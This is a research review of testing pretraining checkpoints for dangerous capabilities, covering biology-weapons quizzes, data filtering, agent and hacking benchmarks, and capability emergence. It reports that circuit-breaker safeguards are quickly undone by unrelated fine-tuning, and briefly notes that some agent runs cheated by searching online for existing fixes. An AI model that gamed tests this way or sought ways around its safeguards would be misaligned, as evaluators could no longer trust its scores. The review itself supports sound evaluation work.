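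O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this attack for its full length, so fully restoring the knowledge would take at least as much fine-tuning as the attack used. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred steps. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations that dangerous text produces. It lowered quiz scores about as much as filtering did, but it quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores, which suggests that the circuit-broken model must still have contained knowledge that the filtered models mostly lacked.

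An unfiltered base model already contains knowledge valuable to a thief. Someone who stole a filtered model would have to collect good training data to add that knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They admit that 305 million tokens is not much in absolute terms.

Filtering also failed to stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A checkpoint that fails the quiz could therefore become a finished model that answers the same questions with a search tool. The extra danger may be small, because a person with the same search tool could also find the paper.

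### Do these results hold for larger models?

Experiments so far suggest that filtering out text on a dangerous subject sets larger models back more than smaller ones, even though a frontier model might be able to work out missing facts from general biology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, with and without text on subjects that included virology and cybersecurity. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text on a subject, then converted the result into the amount of training an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. By this measure, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

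*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the same trend. For its largest models, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the training compute used on the removed subject by a factor of about 30, and removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. Both studies measure how well models predict text, which is a less direct measure of weapons knowledge than a quiz, and neither tests models near frontier size. But if large models could easily reconstruct what their training data lacked, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should have begun to close.

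Some frontier developers say they filter harmful material out of their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained by mid-2025 precisely what they removed or how well it worked. A reviewer of a frontier checkpoint would want these details because, if the developer filtered the data, a low score could reflect missing material that a later training stage might supply.

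### How much does the score change after base training?

If post-training adds little knowledge, a base model and its finished version should get similar scores. O'Brien and colleagues tested two such pairs on the biology questions. OLMo 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 67.3 percent as a base model and 66.4 percent after post-training. Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion weights, rose from 61.0 to 63.9 percent. Testing only the base models would have given nearly the same results as testing the finished ones.

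Newer post-training seems to change the score more. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on a fifth of WMDP, 734 questions from all three subjects. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model scored 59.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 65.1 after preference tuning and 65.2 after reinforcement learning. A longer reinforcement learning run, which produced Olmo 3.1, raised the score to 67.3. They published no score for the base model, so the total effect of post-training is unknown. The model had to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer in an exact form, so better reasoning and fewer malformed answers could account for much of the gain. Post-training seems unlikely to have taught the model enough new virology to raise the score by several points.

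These scores aren't comparable with the biology scores above, because the mixed sample covers different subjects and uses a different way of answering. The finished OLMo 2 model that got 66.4 percent on biology alone got 48.4 percent on the mixed sample.

### The missing curve

The obvious next step is to give the quiz to checkpoints from throughout pretraining and plot the scores. No one appears to have published such a curve, for WMDP or any virology test, using Pythia (an older family of open models with many public checkpoints), OLMo or any newer model. Researchers have done similar work on general knowledge. For example, *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses 25 checkpoints of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model to study how internal features related to MMLU questions develop.

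This gap is strange because filling it would take little computation. O'Brien and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for most of their models. Testers could compare the probabilities each checkpoint assigns to the answers, as they already do with unfinished models. The whole biology section would take about 5,000 short passes through the network per checkpoint.

A crude substitute is to compare finished base models trained on different amounts of text. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 52.8 percent on the biology questions after 550 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 scored 67.3 percent after far more. The *Deep Ignorance* model's margin over guessing was about two thirds of OLMo 2's, or just over half on the robust set. This suggests that models learn much of this knowledge early in a long run, but the two models had different training data, and the smaller run included a mid-training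 stage full of academic papers, which a longer run would not have reached by 550 billion tokens.

A checkpoint taken partway through training would probably also score lower because its learning rate would still be high. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a longer run with models that completed their training on 20 and 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints did worse on general tasks and math.

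### When nearly every model passes

The quiz has become too easy for current models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter programming model, which the company wanted to release openly, with three open models already available. All four had been through post-training.

| Model | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench | Virology Capabilities Test | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench |
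|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 15.9% | 27.3% | 70.5% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 25.0% | 40.7% | 61.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 12.5% | 25.7% | 69.0% | 25.0% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 17.7% | 23.8% | 63.6% | 25.0% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are tied on WMDP biology, with a margin of error of almost two points on each score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments, gpt-oss-120b is ahead by 13 points. A regulatory threshold of 80 percent on WMDP would flag three of these models, and a threshold of 90 percent would flag none. Neither would single out the model that is best at troubleshooting. Meta judged that releasing its own model, which scored 78 percent, was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risks from models already in circulation.

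The same problem would affect a series of checkpoints. Once a model's score reached the middle eighties, later checkpoints would score about the same even if the model were still getting better at practical advice. The quiz should be most useful early in pretraining, but no scores have been published for that stage.

### Tests of troubleshooting

The questions in the harder tests are closer to what a person in a laboratory would ask. BioLP-Bench gives the model a laboratory protocol containing a mistake that would ruin the experiment, along with harmless changes that it should ignore. The model has to describe the mistake in writing, and another model grades the answer. Qwen3-Coder scored five points higher than Code World Model on WMDP biology but five points lower on BioLP-Bench, so the WMDP quiz can rank two models in the wrong order for laboratory questions.

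The Virology Capabilities Test has questions with several correct options, and a model gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set. Five options allow 31 possible sets, so guessing rarely works. Human experts scored 22 percent, below all four models. But Meta ran only the 101 questions that don't need images, and its margins of error are around seven points.

Cybersecurity shows an even larger mismatch between knowledge and practical skill. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges that the model has to solve by running commands. The model with the lowest WMDP cybersecurity score solved the most challenges, 11, and the model with the highest score solved the fewest, 7. The difference is small, so the reversal may be partly luck.

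No base model appears to have a published score on these harder biology tests. Some would be easy to adapt. Meta's own protocol test has 400 questions with one correct answer each, so a tester could compare the probabilities of the options. For questions with several correct answers, a base model could judge each option separately, although the result would no longer be comparable with the published scores. BioLP-Bench would be the hardest to adapt, because the model must write a diagnosis and each worked example in the prompt would have to include a whole protocol.

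A base model would also be at a disadvantage in any test that rewards long reasoning. Meta let its models write up to 65,536 tokens before answering, and a base model has had little or no training in using that many tokens well. Brief fine-tuning on harmless troubleshooting questions would help, but probably wouldn't make up the whole difference.

### From the quiz to the laboratory

Two experiments with human novices show how much results can change between a written test and physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions, some with language models and some with only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The one exception was a long virology exercise, where the models gave no clear advantage, presumably because everyone received the key scientific paper and finding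 the right information had been the hard part.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial of language-model assistance in a physical laboratory. Its main measure was whether novices could complete a sequence of tasks modeled on reverse genetics, the technique of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to language models did not improve the completion rate, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. Novices with access to the models needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells, and they got further through the procedures than novices without access.

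One explanation in the paper is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask. If so, benchmark scores overstate how much a model helps beginners. The scores may better reflect how much it helps trained biologists, who can ask precise questions and recognize a bad answer, but neither trial tested that. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones may do better. A regulator couldn't repeat the trial on a base model, because participants need an assistant they can talk to.

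## When do hacking and other agent skills appear?

Agent skills seem to appear later in training than knowledge does. Only one training run appears to have public scores for complete agent tasks at many checkpoints. In that run, the success rate on software repair tasks nearly tripled during a single late stage, when the developers first trained the model on records of agents at work. No one appears to have published a hacking test on an intermediate checkpoint, so any estimate of when hacking skill appears has to rely on coding results.

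### Running an agent test on a base model

*APTBench* (2025) called it infeasible to test base models on real agent tasks from start to finish, because the models tend to fail in ordinary agent scaffolds. It used multiple-choice and completion questions instead. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang et al., 2026), by a team from Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University that includes several *APTBench* researchers, introduced a way to run the real tasks. The method, Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP), adapts the scaffold and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

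Under ASAP, an agent run is one growing document that looks like a work log. Each step opens with a heading for the model's thinking, followed by free text and then a shell command between two tags. When the model writes the closing tag, the scaffold stops it, runs the command, and adds the output to the document between another pair of tags. The model then continues the document with its next step. The run ends when the model submits its work, gets stuck in a loop, or reaches 30 steps.

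A base model may not start working on a task just because the document describes one. ASAP therefore begins each document with the first three steps of an attempt at the same task by a post-trained model, such as Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5.2. In these steps, the post-trained model does things like list the project's files and read ones that look relevant. The team checked that the three steps did not reveal the solution. Longer openings sometimes did, so the team stopped at three.

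The scaffold also gives the model one chance to recover from each of two common failures. If the model submits before changing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a hint to edit at least one file. If the model keeps repeating a command, the scaffold adds a hint to try something else. If the same failure happens again, the run ends.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. For each report, the model has to edit the project's code, and automated tests check whether the edit fixed the problem.

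The format made a large difference. On 100 of these tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model with 35 billion weights, solved 4.33 percent when it had to write each step in JSON, a strict data format common in software, and 33 percent when it used ASAP's format. The same change raised the score of MiMo-V2.5, another base model, from 14.67 to 42 percent. The opening steps mattered less. Without them, Qwen3.5-35B still solved 24 percent and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28 percent. Using openings from a different model changed the scores by at most 3 points.

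*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified, even with many attempts, because they can't operate the usual scaffolds. This finding and the ASAP result can both be true, since ASAP changes the scaffold. But a reviewer who relied on an ordinary scaffold could clear a model that fixes a third of the bugs when given one that is easier to use.

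Six open base models solved 7 to 38 percent of the full set of tasks on a single attempt with one adapted scaffold, and 4 to 39 percent with another. The weaker models were inconsistent. Qwen3-30B, for example, solved 24.2 percent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) but solved none of them all eight times. Only 17 of 24,000 runs seemed to cheat by searching online for an existing fix, but the models may have remembered some fixes from their training data, because the projects are public.

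### Nine checkpoints of one run

Qin and colleagues then tested nine checkpoints of a model they had trained themselves. It has 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Stage 1 was general pretraining. In stage 2, the team lowered the learning rate and used better data, including questions and instructions but no agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of agents at work. Stage 3 added trajectories and raised the context length from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Stages 4 and 5 continued with trajectories and extended the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

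At the end of stage 2, the model solved 10.15 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. It solved 22.95 percent two thirds of the way through stage 3 and 27.30 percent by the end of that stage. It then improved more slowly, solving 29.95 percent after stage 4 and 30.65 percent after stage 5.

Better formatting explains little of the jump in stage 3, because the model had already learned the format in stage 2. During stage 2, the share of steps the scaffold could read rose from 88.81 to 99.41 percent, and the share of valid commands rose from 79.78 to 97.06 percent. But only 36.33 percent of runs produced code changes the scaffold could apply at the end of stage 2, compared with 63.88 percent at the end of stage 3. The model also tested its own changes more often and got stuck in loops much less.

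### Was it the agent data or the longer context?

We can't separate the two causes using the ASAP results, because stage 3 introduced trajectories and longer contexts together. An agent run easily grows beyond 8,000 tokens, since each step can add as many as 2,048 tokens written by the model and 100,000 characters of output. The stage 2 model had never trained on texts that long. The team used a standard technique to extend its context for the test, but the model may still have failed to keep track of the task.

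Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how mid-training affects agent skills. They took a base model trained on 8,000-token texts and gave it 100 billion tokens of mid-training at a context of 256,000 tokens, once with agent trajectories in the data and once without. They then fine-tuned both versions and the original model on the same 100 billion tokens of agent-focused data. After fine-tuning, the original model scored 59.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the version mid-trained without trajectories scored 60.5 percent, and the version mid-trained with them scored 63.5 percent.

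The trajectories mattered more when the team changed the scaffold. Averaged over six scaffolds, the original model scored 48.1 percent, the version trained without trajectories 49.9 and the version trained with them 59.8. Agent data therefore seems to help more than long contexts and ordinary software data do. Each comparison rests on a single run, and NVIDIA warns that differences of one or two points may be noise. The fine-tuning may also have largely made up for the original model's lack of long-context training, so the experiment could understate how much context length affects an untuned checkpoint.

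NVIDIA's original model had seen almost no agent interactions in pretraining, yet fine-tuning brought it within 4 points of the version that had trained on them. A low ASAP score before a model trains on agent data can therefore mean that the model has most of the skills it needs but hasn't yet learned to apply them.

Agent data comes late in training mainly because records of agents are long, and developers usually pretrain on short texts to save computation. *No Second Run*, for example, describes how the 801-30B team collected 134 billion tokens of agent data, around 1 percent of all the tokens in the run, and used them in the long-context stage. A developer could instead use such data earlier by cutting the records into single steps, or save it all for post-training, so when agent skills appear depends partly on when the developer chooses to use the data.

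### What ordinary benchmarks missed

For most of the run, a reviewer could not have told from ordinary benchmarks that agent skill was growing. Qin and colleagues compared ASAP scores with the average of their usual knowledge, math, reasoning and code tests. The table shows how many percentage points each changed over the last third of a stage.

| Stage | Training | Context length | ASAP score | Ordinary benchmarks |
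|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General text | 8,000 | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Better data, falling learning rate | 8,000 | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | Agent trajectories added | 32,000 | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | More trajectories, longer texts | 128,000 | +1.10 | −0.13 |

The gain in stage 4 could be due to chance, because with eight attempts at each of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 30 percent is up to about 1 point. The gains in stages 1 and 3 are too large to explain by chance. Stage 1 contained no trajectories, so some agent skill came from general text and code alone.

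The flat untuned scores of 801-30B were misleading in the same way. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, they stayed around 65, while scores after brief fine-tuning rose from 70.54 to 72.93. The two kinds of score also ranked checkpoints differently. Their rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was only 0.438 among ten late checkpoints, compared with 0.796 among thirteen earlier ones. The untuned and tuned averages cover different benchmarks, which could account for part of the mismatch.

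Short programming exercises are a particularly poor substitute for agent tests. Yu and colleagues compared ten base models with their post-trained versions. The base models' ranking on HumanEval had a correlation of −0.394 with the post-trained versions' ranking on SWE-bench Verified, which, with only ten models, is statistically indistinguishable from no correlation. The base models' ranking on predicting the next line of code in a real repository correlated much more strongly, at 0.830.

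Their own method tests whether a base model can take the most important step in an agent run. They take a successful run by a strong agent and rerun the project's tests after each edit to find the first edit that makes them pass. They then give the base model everything before that edit and check whether its own continuation also passes. In up to 32 attempts, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B succeeded on 46.9 percent of such cases from one benchmark, and Nemotron-3-Nano, a smaller NVIDIA model, on 13.1 percent. This is an easier test than ASAP, because the strong agent has already found the problem and done most of the work. That makes it useful for checkpoints that can't yet reach the crucial step by themselves.

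### How the base models compare with finished ones

Qin and colleagues also compared two base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on one attempt | 34.23% | 49.40% | 37.70% | 74.00% |
| Tested its changes | 85.90% | 96.80% | 76.80% | 99.77% |
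| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.80% | 63.78% | 28.28% | 57.27% |
| Submitted its work explicitly | 20.57% | 52.17% | 26.81% | 89.02% |
| Produced no code changes | 22.63% | 13.04% | 34.67% | 1.60% |

The base models already did much of an agent's work. They read files, edited code and usually ran tests. They were much worse at recovering from a failed test and finishing the task. MiMo-V2.5 often kept exploring until the run ended without changing anything, but when it did make changes, they were more often correct than Qwen's.

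The team calls this comparison descriptive because the base models had ASAP's format, opening steps and hints, while the finished models ran in the original scaffold. The gap between their scores therefore doesn't measure how much post-training added. For Qwen3.5-35B, the gap may greatly understate that gain, since Yu and colleagues list a publicly reported score of 69.2 percent for the finished model.

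In a fairer test, four base models received the same brief fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and then ran in the ordinary scaffold. The two weakest improved from about 7 percent to about 19 percent. The other two gained about 3 points each over their ASAP scores of 21.85 and 34.23 percent, and the ranking stayed the same. For a strong base model, then, ASAP revealed nearly as much skill as brief fine-tuning did, though full post-training can improve performance much more.

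### Late gains in ZGCM-1

Math and coding can also improve sharply near the end of base training. ZGCM-1, an open model with 7 billion weights, was pretrained on 4.19 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on about 0.6 trillion more. Its developers briefly fine-tuned checkpoints from both stages on the same data and tested them.

| Test after brief fine-tuning | End of pretraining | End of mid-training stage |
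|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.17% | 72.63% |

The math score roughly doubled over the last eighth of the training tokens. But the final checkpoint got three passes through the fine-tuning data and the earlier ones got two, so *ZGCM-1* treats the curves as diagnostic rather than as a controlled comparison.

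The MMLU row gives another reason for caution. Checkpoints from the end of pretraining averaged about 60 percent on a subset of MMLU when the team tested them without fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned version scored only 44 percent. The two tests may have used different settings, but the fine-tuned score evidently understates what the model knew at that point. Some of the rise during mid-training probably came from the model responding better to fine-tuning, which the instruction data in the mid-training mix would help with.

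The team also tested 54 pretraining checkpoints without any fine-tuning. By about 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92 percent of its pretraining gain on MMLU, which tests knowledge, but only about three quarters of its gain on HumanEval, which tests programming. The remaining 1.7 trillion tokens added 2.6 points to the MMLU score and 7.1 to the HumanEval score. Knowledge had therefore flattened out before mid-training began, while programming was still improving.

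### What a review halfway through would miss

If a regulator had examined ZGCM-1 halfway through its base training, at about 2.4 trillion tokens, a knowledge test would have been informative but an agent test would not, because the model had not yet reached the stage that introduced its agent data. The same applies to the model in the ASAP study, which solved about 10 percent of the software tasks until agent trajectories were added to its training data, and about 30 percent by the end of base training.

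A low agent score at the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be safe. It also doesn't rule out danger if the checkpoint is stolen, because NVIDIA's fine-tuning brought out a lot of agent skill in a model trained on little agent data. A high score is more informative. If a base model fixes one real bug in ten before it has trained on any trajectories, later training will probably strengthen that ability.

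It would be better to time a review of agent skills by when agent data enters training than by a fixed point such as 50 percent of the planned tokens. The reviewer could ask the developer when each kind of data is introduced, and test just before and just after the first large batch of agent data. The reviewer could also briefly fine-tune the earlier checkpoint on the same kind of data to see how much of the later skill it would acquire. If the developer keeps its agent data for post-training, even a review of the completed base model could miss most of the change in agent skills unless it includes this kind of fine-tuning.

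### From fixing software to breaking into it

In both hacking and software repair, the model reads unfamiliar code, runs commands, interprets errors and tries again. Meta warns that models with strong coding abilities may also be able to automate cybersecurity tasks. But a working attack often requires skills that bug fixing doesn't teach, such as taking control of a program's memory while its defenses are running.

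Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 provides some evidence for the connection. The company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it says that any such skill "likely comes from general improvements in capability". The model was clearly better at coding than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but its results on four hacking tests were mixed.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
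|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, out of 16, in attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 3.07 | 4.18 |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which the model found at least a crash | 31.6% | 54.5% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that got partway to a working exploit | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws that the model could trigger from a description | 65.2% | 52.7% |

Three scores rose, but the score on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, fell by more than 12 points, far too much to be chance. Better coding does not guarantee better hacking, even between two versions of the same product line. Neither model produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench or the Firefox test. Anthropic's remark also concerns a finished model, so it doesn't show how much of the skill the model had before post-training.

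*TOSSS* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It tested whether models prefer secure code to vulnerable code and found that models built for coding do not necessarily do well. Choosing secure code is closer to defense than to attack, but a model that can't recognize a flaw will struggle to exploit one.

Training on security data can greatly improve a model's hacking skills. In *CyberFactory* (2026), training a Qwen 3.5 model on real vulnerabilities raised its CyberGym score by 28.5 points, to 58.1 percent. Building working exploits is harder to teach. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), fine-tuning a 125-billion-weight model on exploit data raised the share of exploitation milestones it reached from 12.96 to 19.05 percent. The paper also found that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system, depend heavily on the post-training recipe.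 Evaluators can't tell from a base model's coding score whether the developer plans to add security data later.

Developers can also add security data before post-training. *MiST* (2026) combined mid-training on cybersecurity text with supervised fine-tuning, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average cybersecurity score from 48.6 to 62.4 percent. A final round of preference tuning on general data didn't raise the score further, leaving it at 61.7 percent. This is the closest available parallel to stage 3 of the ASAP run, though it doesn't separate the effects of mid-training from those of fine-tuning.

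Base models may be a better starting point for training a hacking specialist. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) applied the same security fine-tuning to the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. On average, the fine-tuned base model scored 15.16 percent higher than the original post-trained model, while the fine-tuned post-trained model scored 5.62 percent higher. The result comes from a small model and benchmarks that mostly test security knowledge and analysis, so it may not hold for actual intrusions.

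For frontier models, the order of events probably carries over better than the exact numbers. Singhal and colleagues list several leading coding models that, like the model in the ASAP study, were trained on long-context agent data between pretraining and post-training. But frontier models are much larger and may pick up agent skills earlier from general text and code. The coding results apply more directly to automated AI research, since much of that work is programming, although a 30-step repair task is much simpler than a researcher's job. For hacking, a rising coding score is a good reason to run security tests, but a flat or low score doesn't justify skipping them.

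Developers could measure hacking skill directly in base checkpoints. ASAP already works on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the six open base models solved between 12.5 and 26.7 percent of them. Capture-the-flag challenges use the same kind of environment, and a program can check the answers. The tester would need opening steps from a model that had attempted each challenge, and would need to make sure those steps didn't reveal the flaw.

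## Do capabilities arrive suddenly, and can their arrival be forecast?

Some capabilities appear within a short stretch of training. One of these is copying a sequence from earlier in the text, and one researcher has forecast when small models would acquire it. No one appears to have published a comparable forecast for hacking or for help with weapons. Reviewers test a checkpoint to learn about the finished model, and a weak score is a much poorer guide to later scores if skills can jump than if they grow steadily.

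### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

The dispute began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and then do much better. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the scoring might create the appearance of such jumps. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so a model's score can stay flat for a long time even though the probability it assigns to the right answer may be rising smoothly.

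The effect is easy to see in long tasks because errors compound. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model can't repair a mistake, a success rate of p on each step means a success rate of p<sup>20</sup> on the whole task.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The success rate per step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the success rate on the whole task rises about seventyfold. A reviewer who ran the whole task twenty times on the 80 percent model would have a 79 percent chance of seeing no successes. The reviewer could still see from the logs of those runs that most individual steps worked.

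*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in general terms how a pass/fail test can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a model's underlying skill z grows with its scale s as z = a log s + b, and the model passes the test when z exceeds some threshold. As scale increases, the recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, while z rises smoothly.

This explains some jumps, but they can still be dangerous. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure policymakers care about may be all-or-nothing. An intruder either gets into the network or doesn't, and an attack tool whose success rate rises from 1 percent to 36 percent poses a different kind of threat.

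Reviewers should score each step and use those scores to estimate the success rate on the whole task, but small measurement errors compound across steps. If the measured success rate is 90 percent per step, plus or minus two points, the success rate on a 20-step task could be from 8 to 19 percent.

### Skills that appear below a level of loss

How a test is scored doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared test scores with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each true next token. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 percent.

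The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and grade-school math in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which they began to climb. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

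Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. The flat stretch and the later rise were still there. Snell and colleagues saw the same pattern on MMLU and on a test of common sense. These results are good evidence that the mirage argument applies to only some cases.

The multiple-choice format may still explain part of the exam result, because a small model can learn facts before it can use answer labels correctly. The math problems have no answer options, so the format can't explain those results.

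Toy models provide weaker support. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of several sizes acquired recall skills at about the same loss as one another, with one exception in the smallest model.

A loss threshold would be useful for early warning because developers track loss throughout a run and can project it forward fairly well. A reviewer who knew the loss at which a hacking skill appears could estimate when a model would reach it. But nobody can know that loss until some model has crossed it. The thresholds from Du and colleagues also don't transfer between developers, because the study kept the training data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the network design fixed. To compare two versions of one open model trained on different data, Snell and colleagues had to measure both losses on the same outside text. The same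 problem arises within a single run when a developer changes the data for the mid-training stage.

Loss is also a weak predictor of the differences between finished reasoning models. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 of these models on six hard tests of math, science, programming and professional knowledge. The ranking by loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by test score. The models came from different families and had different post-training, so this doesn't contradict the tight relationship within one family. But it does mean that a threshold learned from one company's models would work poorly for another's.

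### The same skill at different times

Chance is a third explanation for jumps. A run's random seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the data, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of different seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Someone who trained a single model of each size could still see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on the seeds.

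The team found a similar split in a language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, replaced part of each copy's final layers with random numbers, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, nearly all copies scored close to zero. With 10 percent, some stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all copies scored at least 25 percent. The split remained when the team measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy. It was mostly between copies that had learned to produce a valid answer, which is a modest skill, and copies that hadn't. A partly erased model is also only a stand-in for a fresh training run.

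Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of variation over the course of training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, each trained from ten seeds, with 154 checkpoints per run. The tasks were simple, such as completing a repeated string, continuing a numbered list, or working out which of two people in a sentence received something. For each task, they used one prompt and looked for the first checkpoint whose most likely next token was correct.

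Runs that differed only in their seed learned to repeat the string at widely different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all twenty runs at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then shot up between consecutive checkpoints about 2 billion tokens apart. Since probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced that jump.

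The team also found a likely cause. An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. The researchers recorded the selection patterns of 16 heads just after a skill appeared and imposed them on the checkpoint from just before, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of the remaining computation, but these heads were selecting the wrong tokens.

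On artificial tasks, longer inputs made such patterns much harder to learn. On one task, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps at the longest length, but they began learning almost at once when the team nudged the heads toward the right tokens. This difficulty with longer inputs might help explain why skills that depend on very long texts arrive late, though the tasks involved fixed positions and were very different from an agent reading its own logs.

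However, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that an earlier comparison of training runs with different random seeds found that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages, although some runs differ substantially. This may be compatible with the results of Baherwani and colleagues, who tested single prompts. They found that even prompts for the same task "switched on" at different times, so an average over many prompts would probably look steadier.

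The order in which skills arrive also seems more regular than their timing. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in nine open models with up to 13 billion weights, over at most the first trillion tokens of training. Copying came first, then simple word operations and finding facts in a passage, and multi-step arithmetic came near the end. The rank correlation between two models' orderings averaged 0.81. Models usually learned tasks that combined two skills, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, after learning the individual skills.

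Liu and colleagues could predict the learning curves of held-out combined tasks from the internal representations of other tasks. Capabilities arrived in a regular order when the researchers defined arrival as reaching a fixed accuracy, but not when they defined it relative to each model's own best score.

A frontier developer usually trains its largest model once, so nobody can see how that model would have turned out with a different random seed. The small-model results suggest that the seed matters less for skills that are easy for a model of that size. A dangerous skill that only the latest models are beginning to acquire could still depend on the seed, as repeating a string does for a model with 14 million weights.

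### A circuit that forms early and keeps changing

Much of the work on sudden skills concerns a small mechanism called the induction head. After a model reads "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds what followed the first "A" and raises the probability of "B". It usually depends on a previous-token head, which records what came just before each token. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the original finding, from a 2022 study of 34 models. All the models with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, when induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier text.

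*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked for these heads in three larger open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses about 1 billion for each token. In up to ten checkpoints of each model, Xu measured how strongly every head attended to the right earlier token in made-up sequences. A head counted as part of the circuit if it attended to that token at least 50 times as strongly as a head that spreads its attention evenly.

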